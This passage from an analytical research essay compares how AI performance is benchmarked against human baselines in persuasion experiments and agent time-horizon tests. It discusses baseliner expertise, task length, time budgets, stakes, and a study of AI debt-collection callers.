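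Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The eight-hour tasks would then take the second group 16 hours, so the gap between the tasks would be larger than labeled. As AI moved from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the measurements would understate how fast it was progressing. Persuasion experiments largely avoid this problem by assigning persuadees at random. Agent researchers could avoid it by randomly assigning tasks to baseliners within a field, or by giving some people both easy and hard tasks.

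### Is expertise really worth more in agency?

Taken at face value, the choice of baseliner matters much more in agency than in persuasion. A tenfold difference in time between contractors and maintainers is within the measured range, while champion debaters were less than twice as effective as random crowd workers. AI beat every group of persuaders, so replacing amateurs with champions only reduced its lead, whereas replacing contractors with maintainers in agency could make AI lose a comparison it would otherwise win.

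Part of this contrast comes from the units of measurement. A slow programmer can take 18 times as long as a fast one, but opinions on a 100-point scale have limited room to move, and most people won't move far in 14 minutes. Suppose researchers instead measured how long a crowd worker needs to move people by 8.3 points, as the debaters did in one conversation. The crowd worker might need several conversations or never manage it, and the difference in expertise would look much larger.

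The reverse conversion, from times to pass rates, shows how much the time budget matters. With 30 minutes for each of the four repairs, the maintainers would have finished them all and the contractors none. With two hours for each, the contractors would have produced acceptable results on three.

Now suppose an AI passes half of such repairs under either budget. Ties again count as half a win, so its human-relative advantage would be as follows.

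| Time budget | Against contractors | Against maintainers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two hours | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The example shows that the value of expertise can shrink by three quarters when people get more time, although the AI's pass rate is invented and four repairs are too few for a reliable estimate. A claim that expertise matters more in agency is incomplete without the time budget.

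AI's advantage in persuasion may seem to depend little on the humans' expertise only because the AI in the main comparison was strong enough to beat every group. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to human writing speed and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters, but its effect was still about five points larger than that of random crowd workers. The choice of human group would therefore decide whether that AI tied or won easily.

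The kind of expertise also differs. Debaters and canvassers apply general skill to conversations with strangers, while maintainers draw on knowledge of one project. A persuader with the same advantage would already know the person they are trying to persuade.

| | General skill only | Knowledge of the particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A debater or canvasser with a stranger | A friend, or a doctor with a regular patient |
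| Agency | A contractor on unfamiliar code | A maintainer on their own project |

A fair comparison uses people from the same column. Comparing debaters with maintainers would make agency look more sensitive to expertise, even if familiarity helped equally in both domains. Familiarity might help a great deal in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and they caution that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience trusts. An AI in the right-hand column should also get some of the background, such as the project's records or earlier messages with the persuadee, though trust would be harder to supply.

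Using different people as the human baseline can change current agency results much more than current persuasion results. Nobody can yet separate the effects of skill, familiarity, time and units, so the evidence supports a practical warning about choosing baseliners more than a conclusion about the two abilities.

Running the same qualifying tournament in both domains would help researchers choose people of equal expertise. They could rank one pool of crowd workers on persuasion and on everyday computer tasks, then rank fundraisers and programmers within their own occupations. The top tenth of each group would get equal preparation before competing against AI on new tasks.

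The hours required limit how far researchers can use tournaments to choose people. The tournament that Hackenburg and colleagues held for crowd workers had 9,475 conversations, or about 2,200 hours if they lasted as long as those in the main study. METR's attempts at longer tasks averaged around 4.5 hours, so the same number of attempts would take more than 42,000 hours. A qualifying round in agency would need much shorter tasks, and the people who are quickest at a 15-minute repair may not be the best at an eight-hour project. Researchers could check this by also giving some long tasks to a random sample of both winners and losers.

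## Equalizing task length

A 14-minute conversation and a 14-minute repair contain different amounts of work, because the conversation includes the time the persuadee spends reading and typing. The coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study spent 110 seconds on each reply and averaged 4.7 turns, so a conversation took about nine minutes of their own time. An AI persuader averaged 6.5 turns but needed less than a second per reply, or under seven seconds in total.

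### What "length" can mean

Researchers have to decide which kind of length they want to equalize. Working time is only one of them.

| Meaning of length | Persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues | Agent tasks in Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | A median of 14 minutes, shared with the persuadee | One second to 30 hours of human work |
| Preparation | From none to about 23 hours | General experience, but no knowledge of the particular task |
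| Contacts | One conversation of 2 to 10 turns | No persuadee to contact |
| Calendar time | One sitting, after up to six weeks' notice | Several working days for the longest tasks |
| Dependent steps | Each reply has to fit what came before | From a single step to a whole software project |

One way to equalize task length is to count preparation as part of the time budget. Before Study 2, the coached debaters had about 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice conversations. They then held about 25 conversations each, which averages to nearly an hour of preparation per 14-minute conversation. A programmer who gets 14 minutes and no preparation has a much shorter task.

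Contacts and calendar time matter most in campaigns. In a comparison of single sittings, researchers can keep both constant.

An AI can perform differently on the same work when the task has more steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two openly available AI models problems in a shorter version and a version with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the instructions. The problems were artificial, but the results suggest that the first 14 minutes of an eight-hour task may be harder for an AI than a 14-minute task. Researchers should therefore write separate tasks for each length instead of stopping long ones early.

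### Fixed time and fixed results

Even when researchers agree that length means working time, the usual tests treat it differently. A persuasion experiment roughly fixes the time by giving the persuader one short conversation, then measures how much the persuadee's view changes. A time-horizon test sets a result to reach and measures how long people take to reach it.

One solution is to give people and AI the same time budgets in both domains and score what they achieve. Another is to set a persuasion threshold, such as an average shift of 5 points, and record how long human persuaders need to reach it.

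### Scoring both domains at equal time budgets

RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from 2024, shows how much the time budget can matter. One task is to train a small language model to answer questions. Each attempt gets a score relative to a human-written solution, so an agent can earn credit for partial progress.

In the original comparison, as *K-Bench* (2026) summarizes it, agents outscored human experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight, because people gained more from the extra time. A researcher who tested only one time budget could have found either side ahead, depending on the budget.

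Agents can also spend a long budget in ways that people cannot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) split a 32-hour budget into 16 separate two-hour attempts. On most tasks it counted only the best attempt, since the agent could see its own scores and choose. If an agent has a 10% chance of a good result on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one good result in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The benefit would be smaller for an agent that keeps failing in the same way.

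A persuader cannot start again with the same person, who will remember the first attempt. Researchers comparing the two domains should score one continuous attempt in each, or average several attempts. Counting only the best of 16 attempts would favor agency.

Later agents have caught up with the eight-hour human results. To include RE-Bench in their time-horizon data, Kwa and colleagues turned its scores into passes and failures, setting each task's pass mark at the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's records, gives pass rates of 19% for OpenAI's o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

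If about half of human attempts reach the human average, these pass rates correspond to a human-relative advantage of 0.35 for o3 and 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6. The claim that people outperform agents at eight hours is therefore out of date. But a 97% pass rate leaves little room to measure further progress. It also doesn't show how far the newer agents lead at two hours or whether people would overtake them at 32 hours.

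The more recent *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gave people and an agent similar conditions on tasks that involved building AI agents. Two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit, and the researchers graded them the same way as the agent. The agent scored below the stronger person on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. The comparison was not quite equal, because the agent's average score included only its successful attempts. The people could also use an AI coding assistant based on the same model as the agent, so the test provides little evidence of how they would do alone.

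Extra time may help an agent much less than it helps a person. *ReX-MLE* (2025), which tested agents on medical imaging problems, raised their time budget from 24 to 72 hours, and most of them barely improved.

Persuasion researchers could test the value of extra time by assigning conversations to last 5, 15 or 45 minutes, and agent researchers could give programmers and agents the same three time limits. The assignment should be random because people who choose to stay in a conversation for 45 minutes are probably easier to persuade than those who leave after five. Persuadees in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could leave after the second turn.

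### Measuring the time to a persuasion threshold

Holding the result fixed is harder in persuasion because a single conversation does not show whether the persuader succeeded. Suppose the ratings of 30 out of 100 persuadees rise by at least 10 points after a conversation, compared with 18 out of 100 in the control group. The persuader is responsible for a net increase of 12 people, but nobody can tell which of the 30 ratings would have risen that much anyway. Each program an agent writes, however, can be marked as a pass or a fail without a control group.

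A persuasion threshold therefore has to apply to a group's average. Let *E*(*τ*) be the average effect, relative to a control group, of conversations that researchers assign to last *τ* minutes. The time needed to reach a threshold of *x* points is then

*T*(*x*) = the smallest *τ* for which *E*(*τ*) ≥ *x*

By this measure, the debaters would need roughly 14 minutes to reach a threshold of 8 points.

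Researchers could also convert an AI's effect into human time. If an AI shifted people's opinions by 10 points and human debaters needed 40 minutes to do the same, the AI's conversation would equal 40 minutes of a debater's time. This measure resembles a time horizon, except that a group's average opinion has no equivalent of a 50% pass rate.

If results vary by 20 points from one conversation to the next, researchers would need about 770 conversations and as many control conversations to estimate the effect at one length to within 2 points. Testing four lengths would take more than 6,000 people, nearly as many as took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

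Some persuaders may never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make people look faster than they are. Nadgir and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, which timed people reproducing research results with and without AI. People worked about twice as fast with AI, but a fifth of the attempts without AI ran out of time, so the true difference is probably larger. Persuasion researchers should record such cases as "longer than the time limit" instead of dropping them.

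### Does persuasion level off during a conversation?

If persuasion stops growing after a few minutes, some thresholds will be out of reach however long the conversation lasts. Most experiments cannot detect this because they measure opinions only at the start and end.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked persuadees to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5. The standard conversations had four turns and a limit of ten minutes. The researchers then used a sorting algorithm to divide 84 people by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 ended only about 4 points closer to the AI's position on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved about 44 points, with a large early shift followed by a partial return.

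An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in nine moved by 44 points and the others did not move at all. These two groups may not be distinct types of people, though, because an algorithm that sorts people into groups can do so even when they vary along a continuous range.

The early shift suggests that extra minutes may add little to an AI's effect, but four turns are too few to show what would happen after half an hour. Rating the same statement repeatedly may also make people more reluctant to change their answers. Human persuaders' effect might level off later than AI's, because an AI can present most of its case in its first few messages, while a person may still have good arguments left after 14 minutes. If so, longer conversations would reduce AI's lead, much as the eight-hour budget once did in RE-Bench.

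### Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty

To choose comparable time budgets, researchers also need to know how task difficulty grows with length. Under the usual time-horizon curve, each doubling of the time a task takes a human divides an agent's odds of passing by the same factor. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

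Kwa and colleagues fit the curve by logistic regression, which finds the version that best matches the agent's passes and failures. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that no family dominates. Written in terms of odds, the curve is a straight line:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

As before, *p* is the chance of passing and *t* is the human time. The fitted parameters are *a* and *b*, and the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

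Take the earlier example of an agent with a two-hour time horizon, and suppose that it passes 80% of tasks that take people 24 minutes. Then *b* is about 0.6, and each doubling of human time cuts the odds of passing by about 45%. The curve predicts these pass rates:

| Human time | Predicted pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

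The curve summarizes the results but doesn't explain why agents fail. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical programming problems, an exponential-decay formula ranked AI models much as the logistic curve did. Zhao shows that the same time-horizon curve can arise whether an agent's risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant during a task. To distinguish these cases, researchers need more evidence, such as results from repeated attempts and from checkpoints within tasks.

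The assumption of equal steps also fails for some lengths. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that all the AI systems share. When they fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on others, it did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

The finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI comes from this curve, which is close to straight outside that range. The flat part also makes some differences between AI systems look larger than they are. For example, a system with a 15-minute time horizon passes only slightly more tasks of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

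*BRIDGE* (2026) reports a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time across METR's tasks, with human time accounting for 81% of the variation in difficulty. This is compatible with the flat part that Nguyen and Fithian found, because a straight line can fit well overall across tasks that range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes.

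Whether a short agent task takes people 5 minutes or 20 may hardly matter for a matched comparison, but in persuasion the same difference could separate a brief exchange from a full conversation. Researchers should measure the effect of length separately in each domain rather than assume that every doubling has the same effect.

### How fast should the AI be allowed to work?

Given equal time, an AI can still do far more than a person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. AI averaged 294 words in less than a second, so it produced text more than 500 times as fast.

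In Study 2, the AI that was limited to human speed and message length only tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Software delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds, and the researchers adjusted its target length each day until its messages were about as long as the debaters' had been.

The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Persuadees rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. This suggests the AI lost its lead mainly because it provided less information, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of slower replies from that of shorter ones.

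The number of claims is unlikely to fully explain persuasion, since the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation yet tied with an AI that made 12. Accuracy does not seem to explain it better, because the number of accurate claims predicted a group's effect less well than the total number did.

Researchers who want to know whether AI argues better than people have a good reason to limit its speed, because no one can type 294 words in a second, however good their arguments are. The ban on pasting and a rule against typing while waiting for a reply also slowed people down. A real campaign could give its staff a library of prepared answers, which might reduce AI's lead without making the staff more skilled.

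But speed is also part of what makes an AI useful. The person being persuaded spends about the same time either way, and the faster AI can make three times as many claims in that time. A campaign would have little reason to slow its AI down. Speed also involves more than typing, because a debater has to remember or work out what to say. An AI's normal speed is the better choice for predicting what AI will do in practice.

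Researchers should use the same rule for agents that they choose for persuasion. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, people with PhDs took 39 hours to complete the full set. AI agents took between 7 and 26 hours but were much less successful. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a test of online research, people had 12 minutes per task, roughly the time that many of the agents took. The people tested did far worse than the experts who had written the answers without this limit.

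The main results in both domains come from AI working at its own speed. Comparing a persuader slowed to human speed with a full-speed agent would bias the comparison in favor of agency. A fair comparison at human speed would also limit how quickly the agent can read files, write code and try again after an error. This might hurt agents more than persuaders, since an agent that works by trial and error would have time for fewer attempts.

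As with other disputed conditions, researchers can test both rules. Hackenburg and colleagues found that holding AI to human limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). Researchers could measure the equivalent reduction in agency by running the same agent on the same tasks, with the same time budget, at its own speed and at a programmer's speed.

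## Equalizing stakes

Two tests of equal length can still have different stakes. The performer may earn a reward, the persuadee may lose something by yielding, and an error may do damage. Raising one of these stakes doesn't necessarily raise the others. For example, a £1,000 prize gives a debater a reason to try harder, but the persuadee still loses nothing by changing a rating.

| Kind of stakes | Usual persuasion experiment | Usual agent test |
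|---|---|---|
| Performer's reward | Hourly pay, with prizes or bonuses for some groups | Contract pay, with bonuses for success and speed |
| Cost to the persuadee of yielding | None | No persuadee |
| Damage done by an error | None, since false claims carry no penalty | None beyond a failed attempt |

Researchers in both domains regularly offer the performer a reward, which is the hardest part of the stakes to apply to an AI.

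### Rewards and effort

The debaters in the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were relative to AI. The bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation, or £159 per debater over the study. To find out how much the money helped, researchers would have to randomly assign different bonuses within one group.

A bonus makes a person try harder, but researchers can set an AI's effort directly by changing how much reasoning and text they allow it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) compared human advisers, who could earn a £2.50 commission, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at a low reasoning setting. Raising that setting would be the nearest equivalent to offering the AI a larger commission.

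In one version of their experiment, another participant acted as the chatbot's bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund that the chatbot promoted. This matched what a human adviser earned for succeeding, but it gave the AI no reason to try harder. Investors knew in both cases that someone might profit from their choice, and this knowledge did not noticeably weaken the chatbot's influence.

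Researchers could match effort instead of pay by raising the human bonus until people's results level off, and the AI's reasoning budget until its results level off. METR already does part of this by checking whether agents had a large enough budget.

### Fundraisers against AI

In Study 4, Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuadee's money at stake. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected donations for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give to that charity. The researchers instructed the AI to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes, after which each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus and keep the rest.

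Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

AI's effect on gifts in Study 4 was about three times the canvassers', while its effect on opinions in Study 3 was less than twice theirs. Its lead did not shrink when money was involved, at least at this level. The comparison is loose, though, because Study 4 used only the model that had performed best in the earlier studies, with a strategy that had worked in previous research. The canvassers' effect on gifts was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

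Results from donations of pennies may not generalize to choices with higher stakes. At the study's rate of pay, a persuadee earned £1 in five minutes, whereas AppcoUK's real fundraising for Save the Children had raised about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers' pay was also unrealistic. At £140 an hour, a 10-minute conversation that raised less than 7 pence cost about £23. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation "consequential but low-stakes" and note that AI's persuasiveness may differ for votes, large or recurring donations, and compliance with public health policy.

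The effect on giving also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus and detected no effect from either AI or the canvassers.

Ratings cannot replace missing evidence about choices that require a sacrifice. Some of the same researchers had already found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues summarize that work as showing that an AI's effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated. Information-dense conversations, which shift opinions most, were less effective at producing political action.

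### Choosing a book or a fund

Shopping experiments test an everyday choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a real catalog, in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page that placed those books near the top, 26.8% with an AI chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot that actively promoted them. The persuasion therefore mattered much more than the chat format. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the promoting chatbot reduced its rate only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

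Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the search page and the chatbots. Salvi and colleagues infer that the AI had made people truly want the sponsored books. But most people in every group took the dollar, and almost everyone in a pilot took $2 when offered it, so few of them can have lost much by getting one book instead of another. The experiment also had no human salesperson, so it can't be used to calculate a human-relative advantage.

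Greubel and colleagues did include human persuaders. Each investor in their experiment received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth 25 pence per 100, and decided how much of it, *x*, to put into a fund each time. The investor then chose between two funds that followed the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. A's return minus B's is therefore proportional to

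0.91(*x* − 2) − 0.97(*x* − 6) = 4 − 0.06*x*

Fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and Fund B is better for anyone who invests more, however the index moves. Each investor therefore has a clear right choice, although a third of investors chose the worse fund when they had no advice. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser to promote the better or the worse fund.

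| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |
| AI | 88.6% | 34.8% | 53.8 |

The professionals closed more than half of the gap between ordinary participants and AI. Only 200 professionals took part, so the remaining gap is uncertain. It was weakly significant when they promoted the better fund and not significant when they promoted the worse one. If the two directions count equally and ties count as half a win, AI's human-relative advantage in single conversations was about 0.56 against ordinary participants and 0.53 against professionals. Both figures are close to 0.5 partly because many investors would have picked the promoted fund anyway.

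The stakes for the investor were even lower than in the fundraising study. By the formula above, choosing the wrong fund cost the investor at most about 9 pence on average, and 13 pence if the index rose in all six periods. The adviser could gain £2.50 from the same decision. An experiment can therefore use real money and give the persuader a strong incentive while giving the persuadee almost no reason to resist.

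### When an error costs more than a success earns

In agent tests, the more important question is what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a successful attempt is worth *V* to the person who relies on it and a failure costs *L*. Using the agent pays off on average if its success rate *p* satisfies

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, an agent has to succeed more than half the time to produce a net benefit. If a failure does four times as much harm, the agent needs a success rate above 80%, and if it does 99 times as much, above 99%. A 50% time horizon is therefore the task length at which an agent breaks even when a failure does as much harm as a success does good, and an 80% time horizon is the task length at which it breaks even when a failure does four times as much.

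Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both time horizons for several AI models from early 2026, using METR's data file as it stood in October. METR had not yet added newer models, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

| AI model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
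| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% and slightly behind it at 80%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal may be noise, but it shows that the ranking could depend on the stakes.

The tests cannot support an even stricter pass mark, such as 99%. The curve through Claude Opus 4.6's two figures gives a 99% time horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not report 99% time horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. Broken tasks already affect the 80% figures. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 56% of them to reach 50%.

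This may explain part of the difference between benchmarks and workplaces. Naam's comparison implies an 80% time horizon of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible. The standard for success can also be higher at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

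Even a strict pass mark scores harmless and destructive failures the same, so an agent that leaves a database unchanged and one that deletes it both get zero. Some tests get closer to real consequences by scoring results in money. Anthropic's Project Vend put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop with real customers, and Andon Labs's Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business. In both, a bad purchase leaves the agent with less to spend later. However, only Project Vend risked real money, and neither test has a matching persuasion task.

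### False claims as errors

A persuasion experiment could also set a strict pass mark, for example by failing any conversation in which the persuader makes a false claim. Current experiments do not penalize such claims, and persuadees rarely do either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and persuadees' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

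A penalty for false claims could turn AI's main strength, the number of claims it makes, into a weakness. Suppose that 2% of claims were false on both sides and that errors were independent. AI, with about 37 claims per conversation, would make at least one false claim in 53% of conversations, while the coached debaters, with 4.6, would do so in 9%. The actual error rates varied widely between models, and some models were more accurate on average than the people. An AI could also make fewer claims if its instructions mentioned the penalty, but this would make it somewhat less persuasive.

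### One scale for both tasks

Researchers could equalize stakes by putting the same sum at risk in both domains, charging the same penalty for a harmful error and allowing the same number of attempts. The following example uses £20 and one attempt per case, with invented results.

In the persuasion task, the persuadee has £20 and may give any part of it to a charity. The score is the increase in the average gift relative to a control group. A harmful error is a false claim about the charity. In the agent task, a customer has overpaid a bill by £20, and the performer must correct the billing program so that the customer gets the money back. The score is the average amount recovered. A harmful error is a change to someone else's bill. Each harmful error costs £10.

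| | Gain per case | Cases with a harmful error | Score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | £6.00 | 30% | £3.00 |
| Professional fundraiser | £3.00 | 5% | £2.50 |
| AI agent | £14.00 | 10% | £13.00 |
| Professional programmer | £12.00 | 2% | £11.80 |

Without penalties, AI leads by £3.00 in persuasion and £2.00 in agent work. Penalties reduce these leads to £0.50 and £1.20, so the larger lead is now in agent work. The two leads are equal at a penalty of about £5.90, and the AI persuader falls behind the fundraiser at penalties above £12. A study that reported only one penalty could therefore mislead readers, so researchers should show how the result changes over a range of penalties.

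Putting the same amount of money at stake does not make the two tasks equally hard. A person being persuaded can prefer to keep the £20, while a billing error has a correct solution. Researchers should therefore express the AI's score on each task relative to the human score, using each performer's total over, say, 100 cases.

Performers in both domains should also get to practice before their one live attempt per case, on a copy of the program or with practice persuadees.

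### How high real stakes can go

Researchers can raise the stakes for an agent almost without limit in a simulation, where a mistake can wipe out an imaginary company. The stakes in persuasion experiments must stay much lower, because people may not treat imaginary savings as they would real ones, and researchers cannot ethically risk a person's savings or health to test whether an AI can talk them into a mistake. An ethics committee reviewed both the fundraising and the investment experiments, and in both the persuadee could lose only money that the researchers had provided. In practice, a matched comparison is therefore limited to stakes at which researchers can still protect the persuadee from real harm.

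Cost also limits how large the stakes can be. If the 2,888 persuadees in Study 4 had each received £50 instead of £1, the bonuses would have cost £144,400. Researchers could instead tell everyone that one in 50 participants, chosen at random, will have their decision carried out with real money, which would bring the cost back to about £2,900. People may take a 2% chance of a £50 decision less seriously than a certain one, so a pilot should compare the two.

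Higher stakes are easier to justify when persuasion serves the person's interests or concerns a decision they already face, such as repaying a debt. Researchers can then study large sums without creating the risk themselves. They would still have to avoid false claims and let people withdraw, so they could not test how well an AI could push someone into a ruinous choice.

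## Persuasion campaigns judged against professionals

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI callers with professional debt collectors at a large consumer lender in China, following each overdue loan for up to a year. This comes closer than other AI persuasion research to a long contest with professionals over real money. The average borrower was 1,128 yuan (about $160) behind, so giving in to the caller cost far more than the £1 at stake in the fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

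The AI callers were much simpler than today's chatbots. The lender introduced them in 2018, and the last version in the study went into testing in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Each call had four fixed stages. Software sorted the borrower's reply into one of seven types, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and the AI answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. If it could not classify the reply or the borrower stayed silent, it said a few closing words and ended the call.

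The human callers were professionals, but not necessarily experienced ones. Choi and colleagues follow the lender in classing anyone with more than four months in the job as senior. The callers' pay depended partly on how much they collected, and they lost 300 yuan, out of an average monthly salary of about 5,000, each time they falsely recorded a promise to pay.

### Borrowers on either side of 300 yuan

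The lender left nearly all debts with 300 yuan or less of remaining principal (about $42) to AI callers permanently. It passed larger debts to people by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 299 yuan should be much like one who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cutoff probably comes from the difference in callers. Choi and colleagues applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to more than a million cases and found no significant jump at the cutoff in the five loan and borrower characteristics they checked.

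They scored each case by the share of the overdue payment that the lender recovered, with later money counting for less:

*V* = (1 / *D*) × Σ *c*ₜ / (1 + 0.24/365)^(*t* − 2)

Here *D* is the overdue amount on day 2, when the calls began, and *c*ₜ is the amount the borrower repaid on day *t*. The 24% is roughly the yearly interest rate the lender could have earned by lending the money to someone else.

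AI was 4 points behind human callers on the first day of calls, 9 points behind after about a month and 5 points behind after a year. It may have caught up a little because it was more persistent. AI was still calling almost twice a day at the end of the year, while human callers put less effort into old debts.

These figures reflect other differences besides persuasive skill. AI made the first calls in about 80% of the cases just above the cutoff, which probably makes the human callers' lead look smaller than it was. But two other practices make human persuasion look stronger. Human callers phoned two to four times as often as AI during the first 25 days, and they put more pressure on borrowers through parents and colleagues. On day 10, the share of calls that went to such contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it.

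AI's shortfall after a year was only about 2 points for borrowers with high credit scores and larger for those with low scores. Choi and colleagues suggest that reliable borrowers mostly needed a reminder, which AI could give, while riskier ones needed persuading.

### Four days of AI calls

The lender also ran a randomized experiment, which gives a cleaner comparison. Each month it drew a random tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for the second time. People handled half of these debts from the start, and AI handled the other half from day 2 to day 5 before people took over.

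| Day after the due date | Who called the AI group | Shortfall of the AI group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI | 9 |
| 5 | AI | 12 |
| 10 | People | 2 |
| 30 | People | 0.8 |
| 360 | People | 0.7 |

Almost a year of human calls did not fully make up for four days of AI calls. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

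Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start does lasting damage. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those whose first caller was inexperienced repaid 1.1 points less. Both differences disappeared within days. However, the AI's first-day shortfall was six to eight times as large, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

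The results also give a rough estimate of AI's human-relative advantage. On the first day, answered calls from AI led to same-day payment 18 percentage points less often than answered calls from people. If ties count as half a win, AI's advantage in single calls was 0.5 − 0.18/2 = 0.41. It would be much lower in a comparison of long-run averages, because even the inexperienced callers did far better than AI.

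### Promises to a machine

Both AI and human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by AI made that promise, 21 percentage points less than among borrowers called by a human.

Borrowers who had promised a person that they would pay were also 20 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who had promised AI. Among borrowers who had promised nothing, those called by a person were only 6 points more likely to pay. Human callers could count a promise to pay by the end of the next day, while AI counted only promises to pay the same day. This may explain some of why human callers got more promises, but not why borrowers kept them sooner. Since borrowers chose whether to promise, the figures cannot show how much promising itself changed their behavior.

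Choi and colleagues offer two main explanations. The AI may have been too limited to hold a useful conversation. Its calls averaged 28 seconds, and human calls were 31 seconds longer after adjusting for time of day. Borrowers may also feel less guilty about breaking a promise to a machine. Simpler explanations account for less. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on AI and on people within ten seconds, and AI's longer waits between calls explained only about 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall on the first day.

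A modern language model could handle the excuses and questions that the old software could not. But if borrowers take promises to machines less seriously, better conversation might not be enough unless borrowers believed they were talking to a person.

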